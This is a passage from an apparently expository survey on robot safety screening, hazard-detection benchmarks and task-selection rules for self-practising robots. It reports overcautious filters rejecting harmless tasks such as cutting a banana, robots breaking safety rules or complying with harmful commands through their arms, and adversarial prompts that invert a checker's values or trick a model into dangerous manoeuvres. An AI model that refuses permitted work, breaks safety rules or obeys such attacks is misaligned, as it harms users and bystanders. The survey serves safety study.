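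The way Yao and colleagues built the test suggests that poor visual perception is only part of the models' problem. A program first produced 3,042 candidates by placing objects in risky spots. GPT-5.5 then received ten views of each, with a note of the intended hazard, and kept only the 580 in which the hazard was clear. A person checked 116 of these and found no errors. GPT-5.5 had therefore confirmed every hazard in the test when told what to look for, but it found fewer than a third of them on its own. The comparison is imperfect because the ten views were better than what the inspector usually gets.

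Like the inspector, a robot that proposes its own tasks isn't told what might be dangerous. It has the advantage that it needs to check only the objects near its task and works with real images instead of simulated ones, but it may have only one view of the scene.

*HomeSafeBench* concerns hazards that are already in a room. The similarly named *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether VLMs recognise unsafe actions, including a robot's own, in videos. It takes its hazard causes from a language model and from US hospital injury reports, which cover rare accidents that a model might not suggest. Its videos come from physical simulation and video-generation models. The hazards cover six areas of the home, but not the kitchen, where AutoRT's robots often worked.

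Neither test shows how well a model judges the physical properties that matter to a task. None of the five categories in *HomeSafeBench* depends on an object's weight or contents, so a good score would not show that a model can tell a full cup from an empty one.

### What helps, and how much

Models detect hazards better when they can view a scene from several positions. Yao and colleagues repeated their test with the inspector fixed to one spot and one viewing direction. The F1 score of GPT-5.5 fell from 30.8 to 23.0, and that of Seed-2.0-Pro fell from 34.7 to 17.8. Part of the loss is unavoidable because some hazards lie outside a single view, but a robot with one fixed camera would miss them too. GPT-5.5 gained less from moving than Seed-2.0-Pro did because it spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot.

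Training helped more, raising the small model's F1 from 18.7 to 45.3, above every larger model in the test. Yao and colleagues trained it on 3,158 recorded inspections of eight other rooms, accompanied by written reasoning. For each hazard, they found the earliest image in which a clue was visible. Before that image, the reasoning explains why the inspector should search an unchecked part of the room. From that image on, it explains why the inspector should approach the clue and confirm it. Training on the actions alone raised F1 to 37.8, so most of the gain came from examples of where to go and what to report. Even after training, the model missed more than six in ten hazards.

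Once a robot has chosen a task, it can also direct its model to the relevant part of the image. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study harmless commands that the surroundings make dangerous, such as "turn on the stove" when there is a towel beside the burner. They argue that a general prompt to check for risks leaves the model's attention unfocused, so it misses real risks or invents others. HomeGuard first locates the object the robot will handle, then examines what is around it before judging the risk. It identified the correct risk over 30% more often than the base models and rejected fewer harmless commands. This result is consistent with the confirmations by GPT-5.5, which also had specific objects to examine.

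Giving the proposer the image directly should help for the reasons above, but the benefit is harder to quantify. Fang and colleagues did not repeat their test with a text description in place of the image, and Lee and colleagues kept the image when they tested IVE with parts removed.

When Lee and colleagues removed the verifier, the variety of arrangements the robot explored fell slightly, by less than when they removed the memory or the explorer. But variety is a poor measure of a safety check, because knocking over a glass also creates a new arrangement. They did not count the collisions or falls that the verifier prevented.

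The verifier works from the same view of the table as the explorer, so it may repeat the explorer's mistake if an object is hidden. It also has a record of recent actions and their results, which can show that a stack fell last time but not that a hand is behind a box. Lee and colleagues report that IVE can fail with hidden or unfamiliar objects, and suggest adding more camera views or having the robot move things to find out what is there.

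## Screening proposed tasks for safety and feasibility

AutoRT uses a list of rules to screen out unsuitable tasks before a robot moves. The rules are in the prompt of the language model that proposes tasks, and a second call to a language model checks each proposal against them. AutoRT calls the list a robot constitution, after Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model criticises its own answers against written principles. Because the rules are ordinary text, they work only as far as the model follows them.

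### The rules in AutoRT's constitution

The foundational rules adapt the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, to let a person come to harm. The second requires it to obey people unless doing so would break the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless doing so would break either of the others.

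Ahn and colleagues cut the inaction clause because their robots have limited agency and because they did not want to bias the robots towards inaction. The second reason is hard to follow, since the clause forbids inaction. Perhaps they feared that a model told to prevent all harm would see some in almost every task and propose nothing. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, arguing that for now their robots need protection from people who request dangerous tasks more than people need protection from the robots.

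Asimov's plot illustrates the effect of these changes. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells how a robot on Mercury circles a pool of fuel because its order to fetch the fuel draws it in and the danger there drives it back. A man frees it by walking into the danger, so that the first law makes the robot rescue him. Under AutoRT's rules the robot would stay away from the pool, and the man's trick would fail because AutoRT dropped the first law's ban on letting a human come to harm through inaction.

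AutoRT's safety rules forbid tasks that involve people, animals or other living things, sharp objects such as knives, and electrical objects such as computers. Ahn and colleagues also mention fragile objects when they describe these rules, but the prompt they print has no rule against them. One of their sample proposals is to move a glass from a table to a dishwasher.

The embodiment rules concern feasibility. The robot may not try to lift anything heavier than a book, and it cannot open a bottle because it has one arm. The last rule, the guidance rule, contains the optional human command described earlier.

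The foundational rules specify which takes priority when they conflict, but nothing ranks the safety rules against a person's command. The model has to decide which to follow, and it does not always choose the safety rule. Given the command "how would you clean this mess?", one of its proposals was to unplug a cable from some electronics and coil it up, although the same prompt included the rule against electrical objects.

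Read literally, the rule about living things would forbid watering a plant, but a worked example in AutoRT's filter prompt assigns that task to a teleoperator. The examples therefore help define the rules.

### The filtering call

The filter prompt contains 14 example tasks with answers. The answers assign nine tasks to one of the three policies each and reject the other five with a reason: a new jug for the water cooler and a door are too heavy, peeling a banana takes two arms, picking up a person would harm them, and a shadow is not a real object. Four of these reasons cite a rule by number, so a person reading the log can see which rule the model applied. None of the examples cites one of the three safety rules.

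One call decides whether a task is safe, whether it is feasible and who or what should attempt it. Feasibility depends on who or what attempts the task, because a task that RT-2 would fail may be easy for a person with a joystick. The call can also reword a task to suit a policy. In the examples, "grab the teddy bear" becomes "pick teddy bear", which the scripted picking program can use.

Ahn and colleagues think it is better for the filter to reject too many tasks than too few, so they judge it mainly by its recall, the share of unsuitable tasks that it rejects. To measure recall, they themselves labelled all 259 tasks that AutoRT proposed in 64 scenes. They found 31 that were unsuitable, meaning unsafe, infeasible or both.

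The filter rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%), along with 28 suitable ones. Of the 214 tasks it accepted, 14 (6.5%) were unsuitable, compared with 12% before filtering. All 14 came from the teleoperation prompt, which asks for creative tasks, and the human operators refused them.

So the call roughly halved the share of unsuitable tasks, and people dealt with the rest. With only 31 unsuitable tasks in the sample, the filter's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 71%. Ahn and colleagues also do not say how many of the 14 it missed were dangerous and how many were merely impossible for one arm, so it is unclear how much of the 6.5% is a safety problem.

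No unsuitable task reached the scripted program or RT-2 in this sample, but this is limited evidence that the filter is reliable. Since 14 of the unsuitable tasks were meant for teleoperation, at most 17 can have been meant for the autonomous policies, and a filter that catches 17 out of 17 could still miss about one in six over a longer run. The miss rate matters because the human check on task wording applied to demonstrations, which made up about 4% of AutoRT's episodes.

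### Taking the rules away

To find out how much the written rules contribute, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They generated tasks with three prompts. One included the full constitution, one had no rules, and one asked for bad tasks by telling the model that its job was to disassemble the office and giving examples such as breaking a window or poking a person with a pen. They tested each set of tasks with no filter, a filter without the constitution, and a filter with it.

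| Proposal prompt | Filter | Tasks accepted | Safe among accepted | Unsafe tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | None | 49 | 13 (27%) | – |
| Asks for unsafe tasks | Without rules | 43 | 11 (26%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Asks for unsafe tasks | With rules | 15 | 13 (87%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| No rules | None | 50 | 9 (18%) | – |
| No rules | Without rules | 34 | 5 (15%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
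| No rules | With rules | 14 | 8 (57%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Constitution | None | 50 | 35 (70%) | – |
| Constitution | Without rules | 39 | 26 (67%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Constitution | With rules | 30 | 25 (83%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The last cell is a correction of the 26/39 that Ahn and colleagues print. The constitutional prompt produced only 15 unsafe tasks, so the filter cannot have screened 39. The printed fraction was probably copied by mistake from the row above, where it is the share of safe tasks. Of the 30 tasks the filter accepted, 25 were safe, so it accepted five unsafe tasks and rejected the other ten. Its rejection rate for unsafe tasks was therefore 10/15, or 67%, the same percentage as 26/39.

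The rules had a large effect at both steps. Adding them to the proposal prompt raised the share of safe tasks from 18% to 70% before any filtering. A filter with the rules also caught far more unsafe tasks than one without, which never caught more than 29% even though it still had the 14 worked examples, five of them rejections. In one scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher, the filter without the rules rejected one of ten proposals, and the filter with them rejected nine. The one it accepted was to rotate the extinguisher and check its label, which arguably doesn't break the rule against lifting heavy things.

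Ahn and colleagues conclude that results are best when the rules are included in both the proposal prompt and the filter. The number of safe tasks supports this, since that combination yielded 25, while the other two proposal prompts yielded 13 and 8 with the same filter. Its share of safe tasks was slightly lower than that of the prompt that asked for unsafe ones, at 83% against 87%, but the sample is too small for that gap to mean much.

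The filter caught 94% of unsafe tasks when the proposer's prompt asked for them, 85% when that prompt had no rules, and 67% when it included the constitution. At 85%, the filter would have passed two or three of the 15 unsafe tasks in the last condition instead of five. In the audit's ordinary scenes, with rules at both steps, it caught 55% of the unsuitable tasks. Rules at the proposal step remove most of the tasks that are easy to catch, such as poking someone with a pen. The remaining tasks have already got past a language model with the same rules in its prompt. The filter catches some of these, but two checks with the same rules are less effective than two independent checks.

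### Writing rules from hazards

Eight short rules and a command cannot cover every situation. Sermanet and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AutoRT, argue that a hand-written constitution handles rare hazards poorly. They developed a way to generate rules from examples of danger. They also developed ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise undesirable instructions, as AutoRT's filter must.

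To avoid staging real accidents, much of ASIMOV starts with frames from videos of everyday tasks, recorded by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests an edit that would make the scene hazardous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator draws it. Gemini then writes several contexts for the new image. For each context, it writes desirable, neutral or undesirable instructions, and rules that would forbid the undesirable ones. Whether an instruction is desirable can depend on the context. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dishes.

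Sermanet and colleagues noticed that one can often judge these instructions without the picture, so they also collected by hand a smaller set of instructions that depend on the image, such as "place finger under this". A second part of the benchmark contains situations based on American hospital injury reports, such as a man slicing carrots without the guard on the slicer, and a third contains dilemmas, some from science fiction. The full collection has more than 2.9 million instructions. People labeled only 1,140 of them, all in the evaluation sets.

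Turning thousands of narrow rules into a constitution takes some editing. The method that works best, auto-merge, goes through the list and adds a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. Auto-amending then looks for gaps:

1. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule would go wrong.
2. It rewrites the rule to handle that situation.
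3. It repeats both steps until it finds no further counterexample, or for a set number of rounds.

Under Asimov's first law, a robot surgeon could not operate, because cutting a patient injures them. The procedure identifies this problem and amends the law to allow the least harmful course. Ten rounds of amendment lengthened one constitution of 128 rules from about 12,500 characters to almost 298,000, the size of a short book, which would slow down any robot that had to read it before each decision.

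Sermanet and colleagues measure alignment, the percentage of instructions on which the model's verdict agrees with people's. They do so in a normal mode and in an adversary mode, where the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad but to keep strictly to its constitution. A few of the constitutions they tried with Gemini 1.5 Pro give the picture:

| Rules | Length (characters) | Normal | Adversary | Average |
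|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five amendments | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 84.3% in the last row is Sermanet and colleagues' headline result, and most of its lead comes from the adversary mode. In normal use, the longest constitution beat no constitution by about four points. The model without rules was at a disadvantage because it was asked a vaguer question, whether something was undesirable, while the others were asked whether it broke the constitution. The best score is also probably a little inflated, because they compared 339 constitutions. Amendment doesn't always help, and ten rounds of it lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1%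 to 67.7%.

A long, specific constitution seems most useful when the model reading it is untrustworthy. "Do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing even to a model that has good and bad reversed, unlike "act as a good person would". AutoRT's rules about knives, weight and the number of arms are specific, which may partly explain why its filter held up against deliberately unsafe proposals. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's report on a later family of robot models, likewise found that constitutions and further training could offset the damage done by an adversarial prompt.

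Rules can also block acceptable tasks. In a live demonstration, the checking model rejected cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also rejected a task involving an egg on the grounds that the egg was a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues consider this a moral question on which people disagree. They conclude that no constitution is perfect, that interpreting rules requires common sense, and that people should review any generated constitution before using it.

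For deployment, they propose a "safety brain", a separate, guarded model that checks every instruction the robot's main model sends to its body. They did not build it, but they tried the idea on seven driving situations in which an earlier attack had tricked a model into ordering a dangerous manoeuvre. A second model looking at the same images caught 71% of the orders with no special prompting. Telling it to reason step by step and warning it that the situation was real raised this to 100%, even without a constitution. Seven cases is a very small sample, but this checker had the images, unlike AutoRT's filter.

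### What came after ASIMOV

The original benchmark mostly tests whether a model can judge if an instruction is wise. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, and one of its three parts tests whether models respect limits like those in AutoRT's embodiment rules. The model reads a constraint, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, looks at a generated picture and points to the objects it may handle. The answer counts as a violation if any point falls on a forbidden object.

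On 164 such problems, the leading models of the time broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did worst on constraints about the gripper's shape and type, for example when an off-centre weight would make an object rotate out of a simple clamp. The best models did far better at naming the likely injury in a written scenario, averaging 92.3% accuracy. On video, accuracy dropped by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A text-only filter therefore uses the type of input the models handle best, but the constraint results give reason to doubt that a sentence like "this robot cannot lift anything heavier than a book" will be enough when the model has to judge weight from a photograph.

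Training helped here too. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 additional pictures with constraints, using worked reasoning that lists every object and marks whether it meets the constraint. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for pointing to a forbidden object. The trained model violated constraints less often than any major model they tested, and its reasoning was half as long.

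ASIMOV-Agentic followed on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026) describes it in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* as a test of how well a model that directs other models refuses unsafe calls to the robot's tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Because it combines all three, it comes closer to AutoRT's screening than either earlier version. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google's safest robotics model to date, but the announcement gives no scores.

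*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, treats passing the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark as necessary but not sufficient. A model can pass without anyone having certified the complete robot or decided what it may do at a particular site.

### Whether physical safeguards make up for the gaps

Rules in a prompt do not guarantee safe tasks. Ahn and colleagues write that a model may not follow its prompt, that a small percentage of unsafe tasks will pass the filter, and that AutoRT therefore needs some human supervision. Google DeepMind acknowledged the same limitation when it announced the system, and addressed it with layers of protection from classical robotics.

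Each robot has a force limit and a physical emergency stop button, and must stay inside a set driving boundary. A supervisor stays within sight, and dangerous objects are removed beforehand. None of these safeguards depends on a language model, so a bad prompt or a VLM error cannot disable them.

Whether the layers compensate for a mistake depends on the mistake. If the arm comes down on someone's hand, the force limit should stop it from pressing hard, and the supervisor can hit the button. If the VLM mistakes a box cutter for a sponge, the task passes both language-model checks, and the force limit helps little because a blade can cut at low force. Staff may have cleared the cutter away that morning, but people work in these offices and leave things lying about. The only remaining safeguard is a supervisor who is watching two to four other robots and may be steering one of them. Ahn and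 colleagues prioritized keeping teleoperation busy and accepted that people might help the autonomous robots less often as a result.

The layers worked in the audit, where the operators refused every task the filter had missed. Google DeepMind says the system ran safely over its seven months. Neither account gives the number of times a robot hit its force limit or a supervisor pressed a stop button, which would show how often the outer layers were needed.

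Later work suggests that relying more on one model is risky. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) gave four language models five numeric safety rules, such as a speed limit of 30% when a person is within a metre, and ran them through scripted sessions of 100 commands with made-up sensor readings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, broke them up to 13 times in a session. Its average rose from 3.8 violations to 7.2 when the conversation history was shortened to cut costs, although the rules stayed in the prompt. AutoRT avoids long histories by starting each scene with a fresh prompt, but the differences between models are a reason not to assume that every capable model will follow a clear rule.

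A robot's controller may not work as a backup filter either. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found, in simulation and in 864 trials on a real two-armed robot, that the refusals models give in text do not carry over when the same models control a robot. Models do still refuse some blatantly harmful requests. In the small safety test of *Inspect Robots* (2026), four of six recent models declined in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. These results favor having a system like AutoRT screen tasks in text, before any model starts to move the arm.

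Bajrami and colleagues recommend that a conventional program enforce any limit a sensor can check, and that language models handle only what depends on context, such as not handing someone a tool blade first. Several systems now work this way. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a model proposes motion, but a separate program must calculate where each speed command could take the robot and approve the command before the robot receives it. The laboratory still kept speed limits and an emergency stop, and it claims no guarantee outside the tested conditions. *LEASH* (2026) puts three gates around the model that plans a robot's actions, and a person cannot override them by telling the robot to go ahead. AutoRT, by contrast, puts a person's command in the same prompt as the rules.

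Several of AutoRT's rules could move into such gates. A force sensor can detect a load that is too heavy, and a distance sensor can stop the arm when someone comes near, provided the sensor is reliable. Google's newer models are designed to stop the arm near people using camera images, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The rules against sharp objects and living things are harder to convert because they depend on recognising what an object is, and a simple sensor reading can't distinguish scissors from tongs. For these rules, AutoRT relied on its models, its supervisors and whoever cleared the room beforehand, who would have to clear it again whenever someone left a sharp object there.

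## Choosing which permitted task to practise next

After screening, a robot often still has several tasks it could try. AutoRT picks one at random, regardless of what the robots have already practised. Later systems keep a record of past attempts and use it to choose. Some try to cover all the tasks evenly, some concentrate on what the robot does badly, and some look for tasks that are new but not too hard for the robot.

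### Evening out attempts or successes

SOAR treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound, scores each machine by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the gambler has played it. SOAR keeps only the bonus. Among the tasks its VLM considers feasible, it picks the one with the highest value of

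√(log(N + 1) / (n + 1)),

where n is how often the robot has tried the task and N is the total number of attempts at all the feasible tasks.

N is the same for every task being compared, so it doesn't affect their order, and the score falls as n rises. SOAR therefore always picks the feasible task with the fewest attempts, regardless of how often each has succeeded. If the arm has tried to put the green block in the bowl 30 times and the red fruit 12 times, SOAR picks the fruit next, even if the arm has never failed with the fruit and never succeeded with the block.

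The stated aim of task selection in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* is to reduce uncertainty about each task's success rate. Giving every task the same number of attempts serves this aim reasonably well but not perfectly, because a rate near 50% takes more attempts to estimate precisely than one near 0 or 100%.

The rule can hardly have affected practice in four of SOAR's ten scenes. Each had only one pair of opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer, and normally only one of the two is feasible at a time. The arm repeats that task until it succeeds, then switches to the opposite one. If opening succeeds nine times in ten, closing succeeds three times in ten, and a failure leaves the drawer as it was, opening takes 1.1 attempts on average and closing takes 3.3. Three-quarters of the practice then goes to closing, the harder task, without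 any formula.

Tether, which Liang, Wang and colleagues describe in *Autonomous Functional Play with Correspondence-Driven Trajectory Warping* (2026), evens out successes instead of attempts. They ran it on a robot arm for about 26 hours. The six tasks were to move a toy pineapple between a table, a shelf and a bowl, and to move the bowl between the table and the shelf. At each turn, Tether draws a target task with probability proportional to e^(−c), where c is the number of successful episodes it has stored for that task.

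Because of the exponential, Tether nearly always targets a task with the fewest successes, or close to it. Three tasks with 100, 101 and 105 successes would have a 73%, 27% and 0.5% chance of being chosen, and a task ten successes ahead of the others would have practically no chance.

SOAR drops infeasible tasks before choosing, but Tether may choose a target that the robot cannot attempt yet. A VLM then plans a sequence of tasks that ends with the target, and the robot attempts the first one. If the target is to put the pineapple in the bowl and the pineapple is already there, the plan is to take it out and put it back. Tether draws a new target after every attempt, so it can abandon a plan halfway, though the strict rule usually selects the same target again. Liang and colleagues checked the plans for all 1,946 attempts by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier choice of planner, was right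 94.1% of the time, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was right 95.2% of the time.

The robot ended with 1,085 successes, between 141 and 202 per task. An even split would have been 181. The preparatory tasks probably explain some of the unevenness, because their successes also count, even when the robot doesn't need more of them.

Counting successes fits the way Liang and colleagues use the data. They train a separate imitation policy for each task on its successful episodes only, so a task that succeeds 30% of the time needs three times as many attempts as one that succeeds 90% of the time to produce the same amount of training data. SOAR also trains only on episodes that its VLM judged successful, but it evens out attempts across tasks. When a scene offers a choice of tasks, the easier ones will therefore end up with more training data.

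### Practising what goes badly

FIND uses success rates directly. For each of its eight tasks it keeps the last 20 outcomes, as judged by its VLM, and calculates the share of successes, p. The task's weight is

w = max(ε, 1 − p),

where ε is a small minimum whose value Fang and colleagues do not give. FIND sets the probability of every infeasible task to zero and divides each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights, which gives the probability of picking that task.

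Suppose the drawer is shut and a cube and the mug are on the table. The robot's recent success rates are 90% for opening the drawer, 60% for putting the cube in the bowl and 20% for hanging the mug on its tree. If ε is no more than 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing each by their sum, 1.3, gives probabilities of about 8%, 31% and 62%. If the mug then falls over and the VLM no longer classifies hanging it as feasible, the probabilities become 20% for the drawer and 80% for the cube.

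The minimum ε matters only for tasks the robot has nearly mastered. Without it, a task with 20 successes in a row would have a weight of zero, and the robot would never try it again. Training could then damage that skill unnoticed, since the small correcting network learns all eight tasks together. A task the robot has never managed gets the full weight of 1, even if it is impossible.

Before practice starts, Fang and colleagues fill each task's history with test attempts by the original VLA, so FIND favours the weak tasks from the first episode. New outcomes then replace the old ones. With only 20 outcomes, the estimated success rate is rough. A task with a true rate of 50% will often have an estimate anywhere from 40% to 60%, so its weight can easily be a fifth too high or too low. The estimate can also be out of date. At 8% of the practice, the drawer task would need about 260 episodes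 to replace its history, more than half of the 456 in the six-hour run described earlier. FIND would therefore be slow to detect that a skill had got worse, because it rarely practises skills with high estimated success rates.

The VLM's success labels affect both the policy's training and FIND's choice of tasks. If the VLM wrongly labels the mug as being on the tree, the policy is rewarded for a failed attempt and FIND schedules the mug task less often.

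### Preferring tasks of middling difficulty

The task a robot is worst at is not always the best one to practise next, because a task it fails every time may be too hard for now. RATS gives a low score both to tasks the robot always fails and to tasks it has mastered. It picks the task with the highest product of novelty and difficulty from the pool that its language model writes.

RATS calculates a task's novelty from how often it has tried each pair of object and skill in the task, such as a tissue box and lifting. A pair with k attempts scores 1/√(k + 1), and the task's novelty is the average over its pairs. A pair the robot has never tried scores 1, and one it has tried three times scores 0.5.

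The difficulty score is

4r(1 − r),

where r is the average estimated success rate of the skills the task needs. It peaks at 1 when r is 0.5, falls to 0.36 when r is 0.1 or 0.9, and reaches 0 when the robot always or never succeeds. Zhang and colleagues call this a "Goldilocks" principle and take it from research on children's play. The fuller version of the formula adds a bonus for simplified versions of tasks that failed earlier and subtracts a penalty for tasks that closely resemble recent failures.

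RATS sets r to the lower end of a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from few trials, instead of the raw success rate. A skill with 5 successes in 12 uses has a raw rate of 42%, but its lower bound is 19%. This stops RATS from treating a skill as reliable after one lucky success, but it also shifts the preferred difficulty. A skill that has worked three times out of three has a lower bound of 44%, so it gets nearly the maximum score. RATS favours skills that work half the time only after they have been used many times.

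Zhang and colleagues report the scores from the fifteenth round of one play session in a simulated home. The robot faced a spray bottle, a cloth, a tissue box and a cabinet with a partly open drawer, and the language model wrote five tasks. Every task that RATS scored was new to the robot and got a novelty score of 1, so the choice depended on difficulty.

| Task | Estimated success rate (r) | Score |
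|---|---|---|
| Push the drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Pick up the cloth | – | Rejected, not supported by the simulator set-up |

RATS chose the tissue box and failed in all four attempts. The round was still useful because the failures showed that the gripper was off-centre, and RATS drafted a new function to correct the gripper's position.

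The value of 0.90 for pulling the drawer open is doubtful because RATS calculated it partly from the robot's basic function for opening its gripper, which always works but has little to do with drawers. Even after 50 rounds of play, the full system succeeded in only 20% of the opening tasks in the later tests. With a more realistic value of 0.2, the drawer task would have scored 0.64, higher than the tissue box. Preferring tasks of middling difficulty only helps if the system can estimate difficulty, and its estimate for an untried task depends on which old skills it borrows from.

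### The same scene under four rules

The rules can lead to completely different choices for the same robot. Suppose the robot in the example above has tried the drawer, cube and mug tasks 40, 45 and 50 times, with recent success rates equal to the overall ones. For RATS, assume that each task needs one skill and one object, with no other history.

| Task | Attempts | Successes | SOAR score | Tether probability | FIND probability | RATS score |
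|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 36 | **0.35** | About 0% | 8% | 0.11 |
| Put the cube in the bowl | 45 | 27 | 0.33 | About 0% | 31% | **0.15** |
| Hang the mug | 50 | 10 | 0.31 | **About 100%** | **62%** | 0.06 |

SOAR chooses the drawer because it has the fewest attempts, although the robot hardly needs the practice. RATS chooses the cube, whose success rate is closest to the middle. Tether and FIND both favour the mug. Tether does so to collect more recordings of it, and would stop favouring it once the mug's number of successes caught up with the others, even if its success rate stayed at 20%. FIND would keep favouring the mug until the robot got better at it.

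The best rule depends partly on how the robot learns. FIND uses reinforcement learning, which can learn from failed attempts at the mug. In imitation learning from successes, the four in five attempts at the mug that fail would add nothing to the training data. A policy for hanging mugs still needs examples, though, and only Tether ensures that this task gets as many as the others. RATS saves programs instead of training a network, so one successful program may be more useful than fifty repetitions.

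### Leaving the choice to a language model

A language model can also choose the task by reasoning in words. In *Game On*, Zhang, Lampe and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to direct a simulated robot's practice. The prompt, modelled on Voyager's, contains a description of the setting, some worked examples, the current image, and a growing list of the tasks that have succeeded and failed. The model is told to propose a task that is novel and diverse but not too far from what the robot can already do, and to explain its reasoning.

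The model then breaks its task into steps and matches each step to a fixed library of skills. To stack one block on another, for example, the steps might be to grasp the first block, lift it and place it on the second. If any step has no match, the system discards the whole plan. Zhang and colleagues see such gaps as a signal of what the robot should learn next, but in their prototype people still chose which skills to add, because every new skill needed a reward function.

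They also showed the model graphs of the robot's learning progress and asked whether each skill had stopped improving. If the model answered yes, a complete system would stop training that skill and add it to the library, making harder tasks available. The prototype did not do this automatically, and the team tested the model's judgements afterwards. They report that practice directed by the model produced more diverse data than they would otherwise have had, and that training the robot's policy on those data improved it.

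*Game On* prompts a model to choose tasks that are novel but within reach, much as the RATS formula does, but leaves the model to decide what counts as either. The model may correctly judge that a robot has to lift a block before it can stack it, while a formula based on counts would reflect this only after failures. But nobody can check how the model weighed novelty against difficulty, and it may misjudge what the robot can do, which is why SOAR's developers gave up on free task proposals.

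In RATS, a language model proposes tasks, the formula makes the final choice, and the log records the reason. The model receives the last ten tasks with their outcomes. Its prompt tells it to vary one thing about a task that worked, to simplify or change direction after a failure, and not to repeat the same action on the same object. In a ten-round session, proposing tasks used only 1.9% of the tokens, while diagnosing failures used 40.5%.

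CurricuLLM, another system from 2024, gives the language model a narrower role. A person sets the final goal for a simulated robot, and the model plans a series of increasingly difficult stages leading to it.

### How much the choice matters

RATS has the most informative test. Zhang and colleagues compared its normal play with 50 rounds of randomly chosen tasks and with no play. They gave the resulting skills to a simpler agent that writes robot programs and tested it in 600 simulated attempts per condition. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the two test sets of each type.

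| Practice | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 | 23.2 |
| Random tasks | 24.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 24.7 |
| Tasks chosen by RATS | 49.0 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 32.3 |

Random practice was hardly better than none. Choosing the tasks added 7.6 points, more than chance variation between test attempts would normally produce, but nearly all of the gain came from the object tasks, and random practice did better on the spatial ones. When the full RATS system used the skills, it scored 44.3% with chosen practice and 38.3% with random practice. That 6-point gap could be due to chance, because the test had only 300 attempts per condition.

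The comparison also changes more than the formula, because normal play includes the language model's reasoning about past attempts. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the score. Each kind of practice also seems to have had only one session, so it is unclear how much a second session with the same rule would differ. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in their other simulator but left out random practice there, so the repeat cannot show whether the choice of tasks mattered.

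The real-robot evidence comes from FIND. Fang and colleagues ran the system without its preference for weak tasks, with five runs per version. They describe the improvement as markedly slower and show it as a curve, but do not state the final success rate. Improvement also weakened when they removed the check that uses the small network's correction only when it is expected to beat the VLA's own movement. The direction of the preference's effect is believable, since the full version improved more steadily across its runs, but its size on eight paired tasks is weak evidence for a robot with hundreds.

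SOAR and Tether do not include a comparable test of their rules for choosing the next task. SOAR's experiments compare ways of controlling and training the robot, and Tether's compare policies and sources of training data. Either system might have done as well by picking feasible tasks at random, particularly since their reversible tasks already force the robot to alternate between doing a task and undoing it. A fair test would run the same robot on the same tasks for the same number of hours and change only the rule.

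## Judging success and writing rewards without a human

FIND, Tether and RATS choose tasks from records of past success, so each attempt must be judged a success or failure. When people design a robot experiment, they decide in advance what counts as success. They may put a sensor in a drawer, or collect pictures of finished tasks and train a classifier on them. The SOAR paper, *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, describes earlier self-improving robots that relied on such preparation, including one that needed 500 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each task it practised. No one has done this preparation for a task that a model has just proposed. The instruction "fold the napkin" does not specify which picture or sensor reading would show a folded napkin.

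Two methods commonly replace the human. In the first, a VLM judges from images of the scene whether the robot did the task. This works with real robots but usually gives only a success-or-failure label for each attempt. In the second, a language model writes a reward function, a program that scores the robot's behaviour from measurements such as the position of a cube. The program can score every moment of the movement, but the measurements it needs are easy to get only in a simulator.

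### Judging from pictures

SOAR judges an attempt from its last camera image, using the same yes-or-no procedure it uses to check feasibility. Often the question is also the same, but success requires the opposite answer.

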